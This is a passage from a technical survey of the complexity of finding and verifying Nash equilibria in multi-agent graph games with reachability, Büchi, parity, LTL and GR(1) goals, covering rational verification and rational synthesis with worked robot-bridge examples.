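With Büchi goals, a play can serve more agents by visiting more states again and again, and no agent objects to the extra visits. The algorithm can therefore look for large regions instead of guessing a loop. It uses strongly connected components, which are the largest sets of states in which a path leads from every state to every other. A loop through a whole component satisfies every agent that has a target there. The algorithm has five steps:

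1. Delete the targets of all agents that must lose.
2. Split the remaining graph into strongly connected components.
3. For each component, treat the agents without a target in it as losers, and solve the suspect game for them. Delete all states and transitions of the component that take the game out of Eve's winning positions.
4. If step 3 deleted anything, return to step 2 with what is left of the component. Otherwise keep the component.
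5. Accept if one of the kept components contains a target for every agent that must win, and a path from the starting state leads there through Eve's winning positions.

Step 3 is quick because Eve faces a single co-Büchi condition. The process splits components at most n² times, so the total time is polynomial. Deletions never remove a part that supports an equilibrium, because the larger component containing that part has no additional losers, and Eve's task in the larger component is at most as hard.

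In the shuttle game, suppose each robot's goal is to go first infinitely often, so A's target is *A across* and B's is *B across*.

| Requirement | Component that the algorithm keeps | A matching equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| both win | all states except *crash* | the robots take turns going first |
| A loses, B wins | *both waiting*, *B across*, *both across* | B goes first in every round |
| both lose | *both waiting* alone, or *crash* alone | both wait forever, or crash in the first round |

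The last row shows how strong threats can be. Both robots plan to crash. If A waits instead, B crosses and A can follow, but B then goes in every later round, so A can never again go first without crashing and loses anyway.

If B's goal is instead that *both waiting* occurs infinitely often, and B must lose, step 1 removes *both waiting*. One of the remaining components is *A across*, where B never follows. But B could make *both waiting* occur infinitely often, whatever A does, by following A and from then on waiting in every round until A has gone before following again. Step 3 therefore deletes *A across*.

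This method does not always work for reachability goals, because visiting one state may make another unreachable. For example, the navigator cannot visit ¬x₁ once it has chosen x₁. If the graph is strongly connected, though, one play can visit every target, and a play that satisfies every agent is the outcome of an equilibrium. *On Relevant Equilibria in Reachability Games* (Brihaye, Bruyère and colleagues, 2019) proves that a turn-based game on such a graph always has an equilibrium in which every agent with a target reaches it, even if agents also care how soon they reach their targets.

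For co-Büchi goals, an agent wants certain states to stop occurring, so touring a whole component may defeat its goal, and the algorithm has to choose which part to use. The hardness proof, which goes back to work by Michael Ummels on turn-based games, encodes a formula in these choices. A walker repeatedly passes through the clauses in order, moving each time to one literal of the clause, meaning a variable or its negation. For each variable xₖ, an agent Bₖ wants the state xₖ to occur only finitely often. At ¬xₖ, this agent can divert the game into a dead end, which the walker wants to avoid.

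For the example formula, suppose the walker always picks x₁ in the first clause and ¬x₁ in the second. B₁ loses because x₁ keeps recurring, but it can gain by diverting the game at ¬x₁, so this is not an equilibrium. If the walker picks x₂ in both clauses, B₂ loses but never has a chance to divert the game, so the plan is an equilibrium. Any plan with consistent picks is an equilibrium for the same reason. The walker therefore wins in some equilibrium if and only if the formula is satisfiable.

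### Checking safety and co-Büchi goals

With safety goals, Eve must ensure that every losing suspect enters one of its forbidden states or stops being a suspect, so she has to remember which of these agents have already entered one. The obvious method makes one copy of the suspect game for every subset of the losing agents, then solves a reachability game on the copies. The number of copies doubles with each losing agent, reaching more than a million for 20 agents, so step 2 of the reachability algorithm would no longer run in polynomial time.

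Bouyer and colleagues avoid the copies by postponing the work. They leave Eve's winning positions uncomputed until they have a proposed play, and then examine each possible departure from it separately. Two facts keep these examinations small:

- An agent that has entered a forbidden state before the departure can no longer gain, so Eve can ignore it.
- If p suspects remain after the departure, Eve needs at most 2ᵖ copies, which is no more than the number of transitions in the input, by the same argument that keeps the suspect game small.

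For example, a departure that leaves three suspects needs at most eight copies, however many agents lose in the agreed play. With this refinement, the test takes polynomial time, and the problem is in NP.

Co-Büchi goals do not need this refinement, because Eve can deal with the losing suspects in a fixed order. She has to bring the game to each one's unwanted states infinitely often, so she waits for the first suspect's states, then for the second's, and starts again after the last. A counter records whose turn it is, so k agents require about k copies instead of 2ᵏ. Checking a play is easy for any number of agents, and the problem is hard only because the play has to be chosen.

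### Parity goals and the counting trick

Against a single losing suspect, Eve plays an ordinary parity game, where a short proof exists whichever side wins. Against several, she has to make all of them fail in the same play, and deciding whether she can is in coNP. When Eve loses, a memoryless strategy for Adam is a short proof, but no short proof is known for positions from which she wins. The method of proposing a play and checking it therefore fails, because the check has to confirm that Eve wins after each departure.

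Bouyer and colleagues get around this by counting. Suppose there are ten positions and Eve wins from exactly six. Short proofs that she loses from the other four then establish that she wins from the remaining six, although nobody has proved this directly. The algorithm applies the idea to all positions after a departure and all sets of losing suspects that can occur there, of which there are only polynomially many. It submits two kinds of questions in one batch:

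1. For each position and each set of losing suspects, does Eve lose?
2. For each conceivable total M, is there a list of M winning positions, a short proof that Eve loses from every position not on the list, and a looping play that meets the designer's requirements and from which every departure leads to a listed position?

The algorithm gets the true total from the answers to the questions in item 1. It then uses the item 2 answer for that total and ignores the others, which may be based on false lists.

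The hardness proof shows that the problem needs this extra power unless the complexity classes coincide. It starts from the problem of deciding whether an even number of formulas in a list are satisfiable. A walker repeatedly goes through the list and declares each formula satisfiable or unsatisfiable. If it declares a formula satisfiable, it must pass through the co-Büchi construction for that formula, where inconsistent picks give some variable agent a reason to divert the game.

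If the walker declares a formula unsatisfiable, it faces two challengers, either of which can start a contest by changing its action alone. In the contest, the walker repeatedly names a clause, and the challengers' simultaneous actions together determine which literal of the clause comes next. Each challenger can steer the result if it knows what the other will do. If the formula is satisfiable, a challenger can steer to literals that are all true under one assignment, and the priorities ensure that one of the two then wins. If it is unsatisfiable, the walker can always name a clause that the most recently visited literals make false, so contradictory literals keep recurring and both challengers lose.

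Each stage has two versions, to record whether the number of satisfiable formulas is odd or even. The walker's goal is to return to the start infinitely often, and it gets back there only if the number is even. An equilibrium in which the walker wins and both challengers lose therefore exists if and only if the number is even.

The contest depends on two agents being suspects at once, but in turn-based games a departure leaves at most one suspect, so Eve only has to defeat one parity goal at a time. Brihaye and colleagues report from earlier work that the constrained problem is then NP-complete for parity goals. According to Alluwaym and colleagues, the bounds for reachability, safety, Büchi and co-Büchi goals are the same in turn-based and concurrent games.

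Muller goals are so expressive that deciding whether one side can win surely is already PSPACE-complete, and finding an equilibrium is no harder. Bouyer and colleagues write Eve's condition in the suspect game as a logical circuit whose inputs are the recurring states. The circuit has polynomial size, so the search for an equilibrium still needs only polynomial memory.

### Equilibria in which many agents succeed

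A designer may not care which agents win, as long as many do. Bhaduri studies two ways to express this. The designer can ask for an equilibrium with social welfare at least v, where the social welfare of a play is the number of agents that meet their goals. Or the designer can ask for a Pareto optimal equilibrium, meaning that no play, whether or not it comes from an equilibrium, satisfies all of the equilibrium's winners and at least one more agent.

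A three-agent game shows how equilibria can fall short of both standards. B first chooses left or right. If B chooses left, A then picks between two final states, and if B chooses right, C does.

| Final state | Who chooses it | Winners | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, on the left | B and C | no, A would choose state 2 |
| 2 | A, on the left | A | yes |
| 3 | C, on the right | A and B | no, C would choose state 4 |
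| 4 | C, on the right | C | yes |

B loses in state 2, but going right would not help B because C would then choose state 4. Exactly one agent wins in every equilibrium, although two agents win in some other plays. Both maximal sets of winners have two members, so no equilibrium is Pareto optimal.

Bhaduri gives these complexities, where P^NP means polynomial time with NP questions that the algorithm may ask one after another, each depending on earlier answers:

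| Goal | Social welfare at least v | Pareto optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability, safety, co-Büchi | NP-complete | NP-hard, in P^NP |
| Büchi | in P | in P |
| Parity | NP-hard, in P with one batch of NP questions | in P^NP |
| Muller | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

The social welfare problem is no harder than the constrained problem. For reachability goals, the algorithm counts the winners of the proposed play instead of comparing them with a list, then runs the same test as before. The same hardness proof also works, with the threshold set to the number of agents. In the example with two clauses, the designer asks for an equilibrium in which all three agents win, the navigator and both clause agents.

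For Büchi goals, the search is still quick when the equilibrium must be Pareto optimal, even though the algorithm has to rule out better plays as well as find a good one. The winners of any play all have targets in the component where the play ends up, so each maximal set of winners consists of all the players with targets in some component. There are at most n such sets, and the algorithm can compare them directly and then solve the constrained problem for each maximal one.

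For the other goals, the P^NP bound needs some caution because Bhaduri's procedure compares the number of winners, not the sets of winners. If A can only win alone, while B and C can win together, then an equilibrium in which only A wins is Pareto optimal even though another play has more winners. For turn-based reachability games, Brihaye and colleagues give a weaker upper bound, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which is NP extended with the ability to ask further NP questions. This bound also holds for concurrent games with reachability, safety or co-Büchi goals. The algorithm checks that a proposed play is the outcome of an equilibrium, then uses a single NP question to determine whether some play satisfies the same agents and one more.

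### Goals that compare numbers of visits

Bouyer and colleagues prove undecidability for counting goals, where an agent wants a play to visit two sets of states the same finite number of times. Their proof starts from programs with two counters. These programs can add one to a counter, subtract one and test whether a counter is zero, and no algorithm can decide for every such program whether it eventually halts.

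The game has three agents, B, A₁ and A₂. B moves through the program's instructions and wants to reach the halting instruction. The first counter is the number of visits to a set S₁ minus the number of visits to a set T₁. A₁ wants these two numbers to be equal, and A₂ wants the same for the second counter. The program halts only when both counters are positive, so A₁ and A₂ lose if B reaches the halting instruction.

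Adding and subtracting are part of the graph, but a zero test depends on the past, and nothing in the graph stops B from taking the wrong branch. The other agents' goals do this instead:

- If B takes the branch for "not zero" although the first counter is zero, the visits to S₁ and T₁ are equal, and A₁ can stop the game in a loop right there and win.
- If B takes the branch for "zero" although the counter is 3, A₁ can leave for a side branch, visit T₁ three more times and win.
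- If B takes the correct branch, neither option helps A₁.

Therefore, an equilibrium in which B wins and the other two lose exists if and only if the program halts. Bouyer and colleagues adapt the construction to two agents, and then to two agents with opposite goals. So with counting goals, no algorithm can even decide in general whether one agent has a winning strategy against the other.

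## How the cost grows with the number of agents and with goals written in logic

The bounds in the previous sections depend on the size of the game, which includes a full table of transitions. If ten agents each have two actions in a state, the table has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 joint moves for that state alone. With 20 agents it has 1,048,576. Bhaduri notes that the table's size can be exponential in the number of agents, so an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the table's size can be exponential in that number. *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (2025) adds that a PSPACE bound on such a table amounts in practice to doubly exponential time. Turn-based games avoid the problem because only one agent has a choice in each state.

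### Rules instead of a table

Few designers would write out such a table. Suppose 20 robots wait at the one-lane bridge, a robot that goes alone crosses, and two or more that go together crash. The table has over a million entries for the waiting state, but 22 rules describe the same transitions:

- If nobody goes, all keep waiting.
- If only robot 1 goes, robot 1 is across, and likewise for each of the other 19 robots.
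- Otherwise, the robots crash.

The game applies the first rule whose condition holds. Bouyer and colleagues consider this kind of encoding. Almagor and colleagues use a circuit that computes the next state from the current state and the joint move.

The list of states can also become too long. If each of the 20 robots is either across or not, there are over a million combinations. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Multiagent Systems* (2026) therefore represents states by the values of Boolean variables, and transitions by formulas that relate the values before and after a step. Models written for the verification tools NuSMV, MCMAS and MCK convert naturally into this form. *From Model Checking to Equilibrium Checking* (Gutierrez, Harrenstein and Wooldridge, 2017) describes each agent as a program made of guarded commands, each with a condition and an update. The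 agent may choose any command whose condition holds.

No encoding is short for every game. With five states and 20 agents that have two actions each, there are 5^(5 × 2²⁰) possible transition functions, so any encoding needs more than 12 million bits for some of them. Compact encodings work because real systems tend to follow regular rules.

### Why compact games are harder

Bouyer and colleagues prove that the constrained equilibrium problem is PSPACE-hard for reachability, safety and Büchi goals when rules replace the table. Büchi goals thus lose the advantage they have with explicit tables, where the problem is in P. An algorithm can still write out the table and run the polynomial-time method on it, which takes exponential time, so the problem for Büchi goals lies between PSPACE and EXPTIME. Bouyer and colleagues keep the explicit table partly because the compact encoding hides such differences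 between goals.

The hardness proof starts from formulas such as "for every value of x₁ there is a value of x₂ that makes all the clauses true". Deciding whether such a formula is true is PSPACE-complete. The corresponding game has an agent called the prover and two agents for each variable xₖ, here called Yₖ and Nₖ. In the agreed play, the game goes straight to a final state where the prover wins and everyone else loses. If one of the others deviates, the game continues as follows:

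1. The game goes through the variables in order. The deviating agent chooses the values of the "for every" variables, and the prover chooses the others.
2. The rules ensure that Nₖ cannot keep the game going on its own if xₖ becomes true, and that Yₖ cannot do so if xₖ becomes false. Once all the variables have values, Yₖ is still a suspect if xₖ is true, and Nₖ if xₖ is false.
3. The deviating agent picks a clause, and the prover answers with one of its literals.
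4. If the literal is xₖ, agent Nₖ decides whether the prover wins or all the others do. If it is "not xₖ", Yₖ decides.

If the prover names a true literal, the deciding agent is not a suspect and must have been following the plan, so it lets the prover win. If the literal is false, the deciding agent may be the one that deviated, and it will choose to win itself. The prover therefore needs a true literal in every clause that anyone might pick, and an equilibrium in which the prover wins exists if and only if the formula is true.

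The proof depends on many agents being suspects at once. With 20 variables, there are 40 agents besides the prover, each with three actions, so an explicit table would have to list more than 10¹⁹ joint moves for a single state. The rules stay short because they depend only on whether an odd or even number of agents choose a certain action.

### A result that seems to disagree

Almagor and colleagues also use a compact encoding and agents that try to reach targets, but with the added aim of minimising cost. They find that deciding whether an equilibrium exists is NP-complete. The two results seem to conflict unless NP equals PSPACE, because goals without costs are the special case where every transition has cost zero.

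The results are compatible because they assume different things about what agents observe. Agents see only states in Bouyer and colleagues' games, but they also see actions in Almagor and colleagues' games, so there they know at once who deviated. This makes the formula irrelevant in the game with the prover, because the prover can name a literal whose deciding agent did not deviate, and any clause with two different literals contains such a literal.

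Visible actions also allow a short proof that an equilibrium exists. The proof consists of the agreed play and, for each agent, a memoryless plan for the others to punish it if it deviates. Each plan needs one joint action per state, so with 20 agents and five states the plans contain at most 100 joint actions in total. An algorithm can check a plan in polynomial time by computing the minimum-weight path to the target that the deviating agent can still take.

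Almagor and colleagues claim that an algorithm can compute the best punishment in polynomial time. Their method compares all joint actions of the other agents, which number 2¹⁹ for 20 agents with two actions each. Finding a joint action that keeps the game away from a target can amount to finding an input that satisfies a circuit, which is NP-complete. The claim therefore holds only for a fixed number of agents, unless P = NP. The NP bound still holds, because a proof can supply the joint actions and the algorithm only has to check them.

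For a fixed number of agents, Almagor and colleagues' method finds all Pareto optimal equilibria in polynomial time if the costs are small whole numbers. It copies the game once for each set of agents that may already have reached their targets, so each additional agent doubles the number of copies. Large costs make the problem NP-hard even for two agents, because the agents may have to split a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums.

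### Goals as automata and formulas

So far each goal has been a simple condition on the states of the game. If designers write goals as automata or formulas instead, it takes computation both to translate them into deterministic automata and to search for an equilibrium in the resulting game.

| Goals | Size of the deterministic automata | Deciding whether a suitable equilibrium exists |
|---|---|---|
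| deterministic Büchi automata | no translation needed | PSPACE-hard, in EXPTIME |
| deterministic automata on finite runs | no translation needed | PSPACE-complete |
| nondeterministic automata on finite runs | up to exponential | EXPTIME-complete |
| alternating automata on finite runs | up to doubly exponential | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| LTL | up to doubly exponential | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1), a fragment of LTL | polynomial | polynomial time for a fixed number of agents |

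The entry for Büchi automata is from Bouyer and colleagues and assumes that agents see only states. In the other rows, agents see each other's actions. In the two LTL rows, the designer also gives a formula and asks whether the outcome of some equilibrium satisfies it. In the GR(1) row, that formula must also be in GR(1).

Deterministic automata need no translation, but following several of them at once can take a very large number of steps. Suppose ten automata cycle through 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23 and 29 states respectively. They have only 129 states in total, but if they start together, they take 6,469,693,230 steps to all return to their starting states at the same time. If every agent's success depends on that moment, the agreed play has to be at least that long. An algorithm can generate the play one step at a time and store only the current state of each automaton, which takes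 little memory but possibly a very long time.

In *Nash Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Multiagent Concurrent Games*, Rajasekaran and Vardi (2021) prove PSPACE-hardness by reduction from the problem of deciding whether some input makes every automaton in a list accept. They adapt the agents' goals so that the automata have to accept together. The automata problem itself involves no conflict between agents.

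One algorithm handles the conflicts between agents separately from the combination of their goals. For each agent that must lose, it solves a safety game on that agent's automaton alone, in which the other agents try to keep the automaton from accepting. Solving each game takes time linear in its size. The algorithm then removes every joint move that would let a losing agent deviate to a state where the others can no longer stop its automaton from accepting. Finally, it searches the product of all the automata for a play in which exactly the intended agents win. Only this search uses the product, whose size is exponential in the number of agents.

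An automaton that reads joint moves can be very large because it needs a transition for each joint move. Rajasekaran and Vardi (2022), in *Verification and Realizability in Finite-Horizon Multiagent Systems*, therefore also consider automata that read the actions of only a few agents. With 20 robots and two actions each, an automaton for a goal that concerns only two robots needs four transitions per state instead of over a million. The complexity classes in their results stay the same.

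### The price of short goals

A nondeterministic automaton can be exponentially smaller than the smallest deterministic one for the same goal. Rajasekaran and Vardi show that this difference in size alone makes the problem EXPTIME-hard, even with only two agents. In their proof, one agent writes out, symbol by symbol, a computation of a machine with n memory cells. The other agent chooses the machine's move at certain branching points, and wins if the record contains an error or the machine rejects its input.

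Checking for errors means comparing symbols about n places apart. A nondeterministic automaton can guess where the error will be, store a few symbols and compare them with the matching ones later. A deterministic automaton can't guess, so it must always store about the last n symbols, which can take exponentially many states.

Alternating automata can be smaller still, because they can also require several continuations to succeed at once. An LTLf formula translates into an alternating automaton of linear size. Rajasekaran and Vardi prove 2EXPTIME-hardness by giving one agent an LTLf goal φ and the other a goal that no play can meet. An equilibrium in which both lose exists if and only if the first agent cannot force φ. Finding equilibria is therefore at least as hard as ordinary synthesis against an opponent, which is 2EXPTIME-complete for LTLf. Adding agents doesn't change the class, because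 the product of several doubly exponential automata is still doubly exponential.

Checking whether given controllers, one for each agent, form an equilibrium with the right winners is PSPACE-complete for all three kinds of finite-run automata. Because all the strategies are fixed, no opponent can exploit a wrong guess, so the algorithm can use the short automata without making them deterministic. Short goals therefore increase the complexity only when the algorithm also has to find the strategies.

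Full LTL behaves the same way. Checking an LTL formula on a system without opponents is possible in PSPACE, but finding an equilibrium for agents with LTL goals is 2EXPTIME-complete. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) reports that this holds for both explicit and compact descriptions of the game. The LTL goals require so much computation that the encoding of the transitions does not change the complexity class. *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* avoids this effect by using reachability goals and a compact model. Even so, checking whether given strategies form a Nash equilibrium is EXPTIME-complete in its probabilistic games.

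### A cheaper kind of formula

GR(1), short for "general reactivity of rank 1", restricts LTL to formulas of the form

(G F ψ₁ and … and G F ψₘ) → (G F θ₁ and … and G F θₙ),

where each ψ and θ concerns only the current state. The formula means that if all the ψ conditions hold infinitely often, then so do all the θ conditions. In the shuttle game, robot A could have the goal

G F (a and b) → G F (a and not b),

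meaning that if the rounds never stop, A goes first infinitely often.

To follow such a goal, an algorithm needs only two counters, one for the next ψ condition due and one for the next θ condition. This makes (m + 1) · (n + 1) copies of each state, so A's goal needs four copies, and a goal with five conditions on each side needs 36. The resulting game is simple enough to solve in polynomial time. Gutierrez and colleagues then look for an equilibrium in three steps:

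1. For each agent, compute the states from which the others can make its goal fail.
2. For each possible set of winners, delete the states and joint moves from which a losing agent could escape punishment.
3. In what remains, search for a play that satisfies the winners' goals and the designer's formula.

Suppose B's goal is A's with the two robots swapped, and the designer requires the rounds to continue forever. Either robot can always stop the rounds by refusing to move, and its goal then holds because the condition on the left fails. So neither robot can punish the other from any state. Step 2 therefore leaves nothing unless both robots win, so each robot goes first infinitely often in every equilibrium that meets the designer's requirement. A crash would also meet both robots' goals, and only the designer's requirement rules it out.

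If the designer's formula is in full LTL while the agents' goals stay in GR(1), the problem is PSPACE-complete. The designer's formula alone makes it PSPACE-hard. If every agent's goal is always true, every play is the outcome of an equilibrium, so the problem is to decide whether some play satisfies the formula, which is ordinary LTL model checking.

If the designer's formula is in GR(1) too, the running time is polynomial for any fixed number of agents. Gutierrez and colleagues call the problem fixed-parameter tractable, but their bound doesn't establish this, because the exponent of the input size would have to stay the same as the number of agents grows. Their construction raises the size of the goals to the power of the number of agents. With 36 copies per goal, it multiplies the number of states by up to 1,296 for two agents, about 60 million for five, and more than 10¹⁵ for ten.

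## Verifying a system whose agents pursue their own goals

The algorithms in the last two sections look for an equilibrium that a designer could put into operation. Equilibria can also help predict what a system will do when its agents belong to different owners, and the predicted outcome can be much better than the worst case. On the bridge, robot A has no winning strategy against a hostile B. But if B also wants to cross, both robots cross in every pure Nash equilibrium, because each can cross against any fixed strategy of the other, by following if the other goes and going at once if it never does.

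Randomised strategies do not change this. Suppose B plans to go at step t and to follow A if A goes earlier. The plan fails only if A goes for the first time at exactly step t, and the probability of that tends to zero as t grows. Each robot can therefore bring its probability of crossing as close to 1 as it likes, so in any equilibrium each robot crosses with probability 1.

### Questions about equilibria

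Gutierrez and colleagues argue that ordinary verification is a poor fit for such systems. It compares all possible runs of a system with one specification, but agents that work for different people each have a specification of their own. Moreover, some runs that are possible in principle will never happen, because an agent would have to act against its own goal. Rational verification therefore checks a property φ only on the plays that equilibria produce. It asks two main questions, known as E-Nash and A-Nash:

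- Does φ hold in some Nash equilibrium?
- Does φ hold in every Nash equilibrium?

Both questions can be restated by adding an observer to the game, an agent that never has a choice and whose goal is φ. The first question is then the constrained equilibrium problem of whether there is an equilibrium in which the observer wins. The second is whether there is no equilibrium in which the observer loses. If φ and the agents' goals are all Büchi goals, both questions are therefore solvable in polynomial time. For reachability, safety and co-Büchi goals, the first question is in NP and the second in coNP.

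A designer who controls only one agent has a third question: does the controller meet its goal against every rational reply? A rational reply is a combination of strategies for the other agents in which none of them can gain by changing only its own strategy while the controller stays the same. The controlled agent itself might gain by changing strategy, but this doesn't matter because it will follow its program anyway.

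Suppose that A wants to cross first and B only wants to get across. The answers to these questions differ, even on this small example:

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does A cross first in some equilibrium? | yes | A goes and B follows |
| Does A cross first in every equilibrium? | no | B may go first and A follow |
| Does a controller that always goes cross first against every rational reply? | yes | B crosses only if it lets A go first |
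| Does that controller cross first against every behaviour of B? | no | B may go at the same moment |

By committing itself to going, A removes the equilibrium in which B goes first.

The answer to the second question can be "yes" simply because the game has no pure equilibrium. For example, if B's only goal is to stop A, no pure equilibrium exists, so every property holds in all pure equilibria, including both "the robots crash" and "the robots never crash". Gutierrez and colleagues therefore ask separately whether an equilibrium exists, and call a system without one inherently unstable.

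### Checking a given controller

Brice reduces the third question to the second by building the controller into the game, which gives a product where the controlled agent has no choices. If A's controller always goes, only B has decisions to make. If B goes at the first step, the robots crash, and if it waits, A crosses and B can follow. A fails to cross first only if they crash. B could avoid the crash by waiting, so no equilibrium of the product ends in one, and the controller passes.

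Some controllers leave choices open. For example, a controller for A might let it go or wait while both robots are waiting, but make it go once B is across. Brice adds an agent called Demon that makes the open choices. Demon is indifferent to the outcome, so it never has a reason to change its strategy, and the controller passes only if every way of making the choices is acceptable. If A's goal is just to get across, this controller passes. Whatever Demon chooses, B has a way across, so B crosses in every equilibrium, and A either crosses before B or follows it.

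In turn-based parity games, checking a fixed controller is coNP-complete. A "no" answer has a short proof, namely an equilibrium in the product of the game and the controller where the controlled agent loses. Checking a controller in concurrent games also reduces to looking for such an equilibrium, but for parity goals the problem moves to the larger class of problems solvable in polynomial time with one round of parallel queries to an NP oracle.

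### Two kinds of rational synthesis

*Rational Synthesis* (Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig, 2009) introduced the problem of constructing a controller for a system whose environment consists of agents with their own goals. The input is a goal for the system and a goal for each agent, and the output is a strategy for each of them. The resulting play must meet the system's goal, and the agents' strategies must be a rational reply to the system's strategy. A rational reply can be defined by Nash equilibrium or by another notion of stability, such as dominant strategies, where each agent's strategy is its best choice whatever the others do.

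One example is a file-sharing network with two agents. At each step, each agent decides whether to upload and whether to try to download, and a download succeeds only if the other agent uploads at the same step. Each agent wants to download successfully infinitely often and has no interest in uploading. Agent 0 cannot achieve its goal alone, because agent 1 may never upload. But agent 0 can use a strategy known as tit for tat, in which it always tries to download, uploads at the first step, and from then on uploads exactly when agent 1 did so one step earlier. Agent 1 then gets infinitely many files only if it uploads infinitely often, in which case agent 0 meets its goal too.

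This form of the problem is called cooperative because it assumes that the other agents adopt the strategies suggested to them. Fisman and colleagues defend the assumption with the example of a technical standard published by a body such as the IEEE. A programmer who implements the standard expects other programs to implement it too, and if the standard is a Nash equilibrium, nobody gains by writing a program that departs from it. For yes-or-no goals, cooperative synthesis is again the constrained equilibrium problem, with the constraint that the system wins. Exempting the system's own strategy from the stability condition makes no difference here, because a winner has nothing to gain by deviating.

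Kupferman, Perelli and Vardi (2016), in *Synthesis with rational environments*, consider it too optimistic in many cases to assume that agents will follow a suggested strategy. An agent may choose a different strategy that serves it equally well, and sometimes there is no way to suggest a strategy. In the file-sharing example, one cooperative solution has both agents always upload and always try to download. But agent 1 would do just as well if it never uploaded, and agent 0 would then get nothing. Non-cooperative synthesis therefore looks for a strategy for the system alone that achieves the system's goal against every rational reply. In the example, tit for tat is such a strategy, but always uploading is not.

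The two forms can differ greatly. Almagor, Kupferman and Perelli's *Synthesis of Controllable Nash Equilibria in Quantitative Objective Games* describes cooperative synthesis as relying on the best equilibrium and non-cooperative synthesis as preparing for the worst. In one of its games, ten agents each set a switch. Agents 1 to 9 each win if their own switch is on and agent 10's is off. Agent 10 wins if its own switch is on or if all the others are. If only agent 10's switch is off, all ten agents win. If only agent 10's switch is on, it is the sole winner, and this is an equilibrium too, because none of the other nine can win by changing its own switch.

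### Why preparing for every equilibrium is harder

Let agent 0 be the system and agents 1 to n its environment. The two forms then differ in how the choices alternate:

- Cooperative: there are strategies σ₀, σ₁, …, σₙ such that agent 0 wins and no change of strategy by a single other agent turns it from a loser into a winner.
- Non-cooperative: there is a strategy σ₀ such that, for all strategies σ₁, …, σₙ, either agent 0 wins or there is a change of strategy by a single other agent that turns it from a loser into a winner.

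In the cooperative form, it is enough to find one good play and the threats that protect it. In the non-cooperative form, σ₀ must ensure that for every play that is bad for agent 0, some other agent can gain by leaving it. Whether that agent gains depends partly on what σ₀ does afterwards, so σ₀ has to reward agents for leaving bad plays, as tit for tat does when it resumes uploading.

The first proof for LTL goals overlooked the extra alternation and so gave a bound one exponential too low. Kupferman and Shenwald's *The Complexity of LTL Rational Synthesis* has since shown that both forms are as hard as ordinary LTL synthesis, and it also explains why simultaneous moves add to the difficulty. In a turn-based game, one agent that would gain by deviating is enough to rule out a bad play, but in a concurrent game the same joint move can be a deviation by agent 1 from one bad play and by agent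 2 from another. After that move, σ₀ may have to reward both agents at once.

### A game between Eve and Adam

Condurache, Oualhadj and Troquard (2018), in *The Complexity of Rational Synthesis for Concurrent Games*, turn non-cooperative synthesis into a turn-based game inspired by the suspect game. Eve acts for agent 0 and tries to show that some other agent would want to leave any play that agent 0 loses. Adam acts for all the other agents. Each round starts from a position that consists of a state and two sets of agents, W and D. The set W contains agents to whom Eve has promised success if they follow her instructions, and D contains agents that have turned down such a promise. Both sets are empty at the start. A round has four moves:

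1. Eve chooses an action for agent 0 and one for each agent in W.
2. Adam proposes an action for every agent except agent 0.
3. Eve sees the proposal and may suggest a different action to any agent outside W and D.
4. Adam chooses the final actions, which determine the next state.

An agent that accepts Eve's suggestion joins W, and one that rejects it joins D, provided that all the others act as Adam proposed. An agent in W moves to D as soon as it deviates from the action that Eve chose for it in move 1, and no agent ever leaves D. Each agent changes status at most twice, so both sets eventually stop changing.

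Eve wins if the play meets two conditions for these final sets:

- Every agent in W meets its goal.
- Agent 0 meets its goal, or some agent in D does not.

The second condition allows agent 0 to lose when another agent has lost after passing up a guaranteed win. That agent would have done better by taking the win, so the play does not result from a rational reply.

In the bridge example, suppose A is agent 0. A's goal is to cross first, and B's is to get across. Eve chooses "go" for A and suggests that B wait. Adam's proposal in move 2 makes no difference, because B is the only other agent.

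| Position | Adam's final action for B | Next position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *both waiting* | go | *crash*, B in D | Eve wins, because B turned down her suggestion and lost |
| *both waiting* | wait | *A across*, B in W | A has met its goal, and Eve now chooses "go" for B |
| *A across*, B in W | go | *both across*, B in W | Eve wins, because both robots met their goals |
| *A across*, B in W | wait | *A across*, B in D | Eve wins, because A met its goal and W is empty |

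Eve wins in every case, and her choices for A form the controller that always goes.

### The bounds

For reachability goals, the algorithm adds a third set to each position, containing the agents that have already reached their targets. The three sets do not change within a loop, so the algorithm can stop a play as soon as a position repeats and tell from that position who has won. With 20 agents and five states, there are more than 10¹⁵ possible positions, each consisting of a state and three sets. But the sets can change only a few times per agent, so a single play passes through at most about 90,000 positions before one repeats. An algorithm can therefore explore all plays one after another while storing only the current one, which takes polynomial memory but possibly exponential time.

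Safety, Büchi and co-Büchi goals work in a similar way. Muller goals need a record of the order in which the play last visited the states. This makes the game exponentially larger, and the algorithm takes exponential time.

| Goal | Cooperative | Non-cooperative | Non-cooperative, fixed number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability, safety, co-Büchi | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | P |
| Büchi | P-complete | PSPACE-complete | P |
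| Muller | PSPACE-complete | in EXPTIME | in PSPACE |

The hardness results for the non-cooperative form already hold for turn-based games, which *The Complexity of Rational Synthesis* (Condurache, Filiot and colleagues, 2016) studied earlier. For turn-based parity games, Brice cites results that the problem is PSPACE-hard and in EXPTIME. The difference between the cooperative and non-cooperative forms is clearest for Büchi goals, where the problem is in P with cooperative agents but, with non-cooperative agents, is as hard as for the other three simple goals.

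### A gap in the construction, and a repair

If Eve wins the game, agent 0 has a strategy that solves the non-cooperative problem. Condurache and colleagues also state the converse, that Eve wins whenever a solution exists, but it fails in some games where several other agents choose at the same time, for two reasons.

The first is that Adam can change several actions at once. Suppose two agents each say yes or no, and everyone wins unless both say no. "Both no" is not an equilibrium, since either agent could win by switching to yes. But Adam can propose "both yes" in move 2 and switch to "both no" in move 4. Because both agents' actions changed, the rules put neither in D, and Eve loses.

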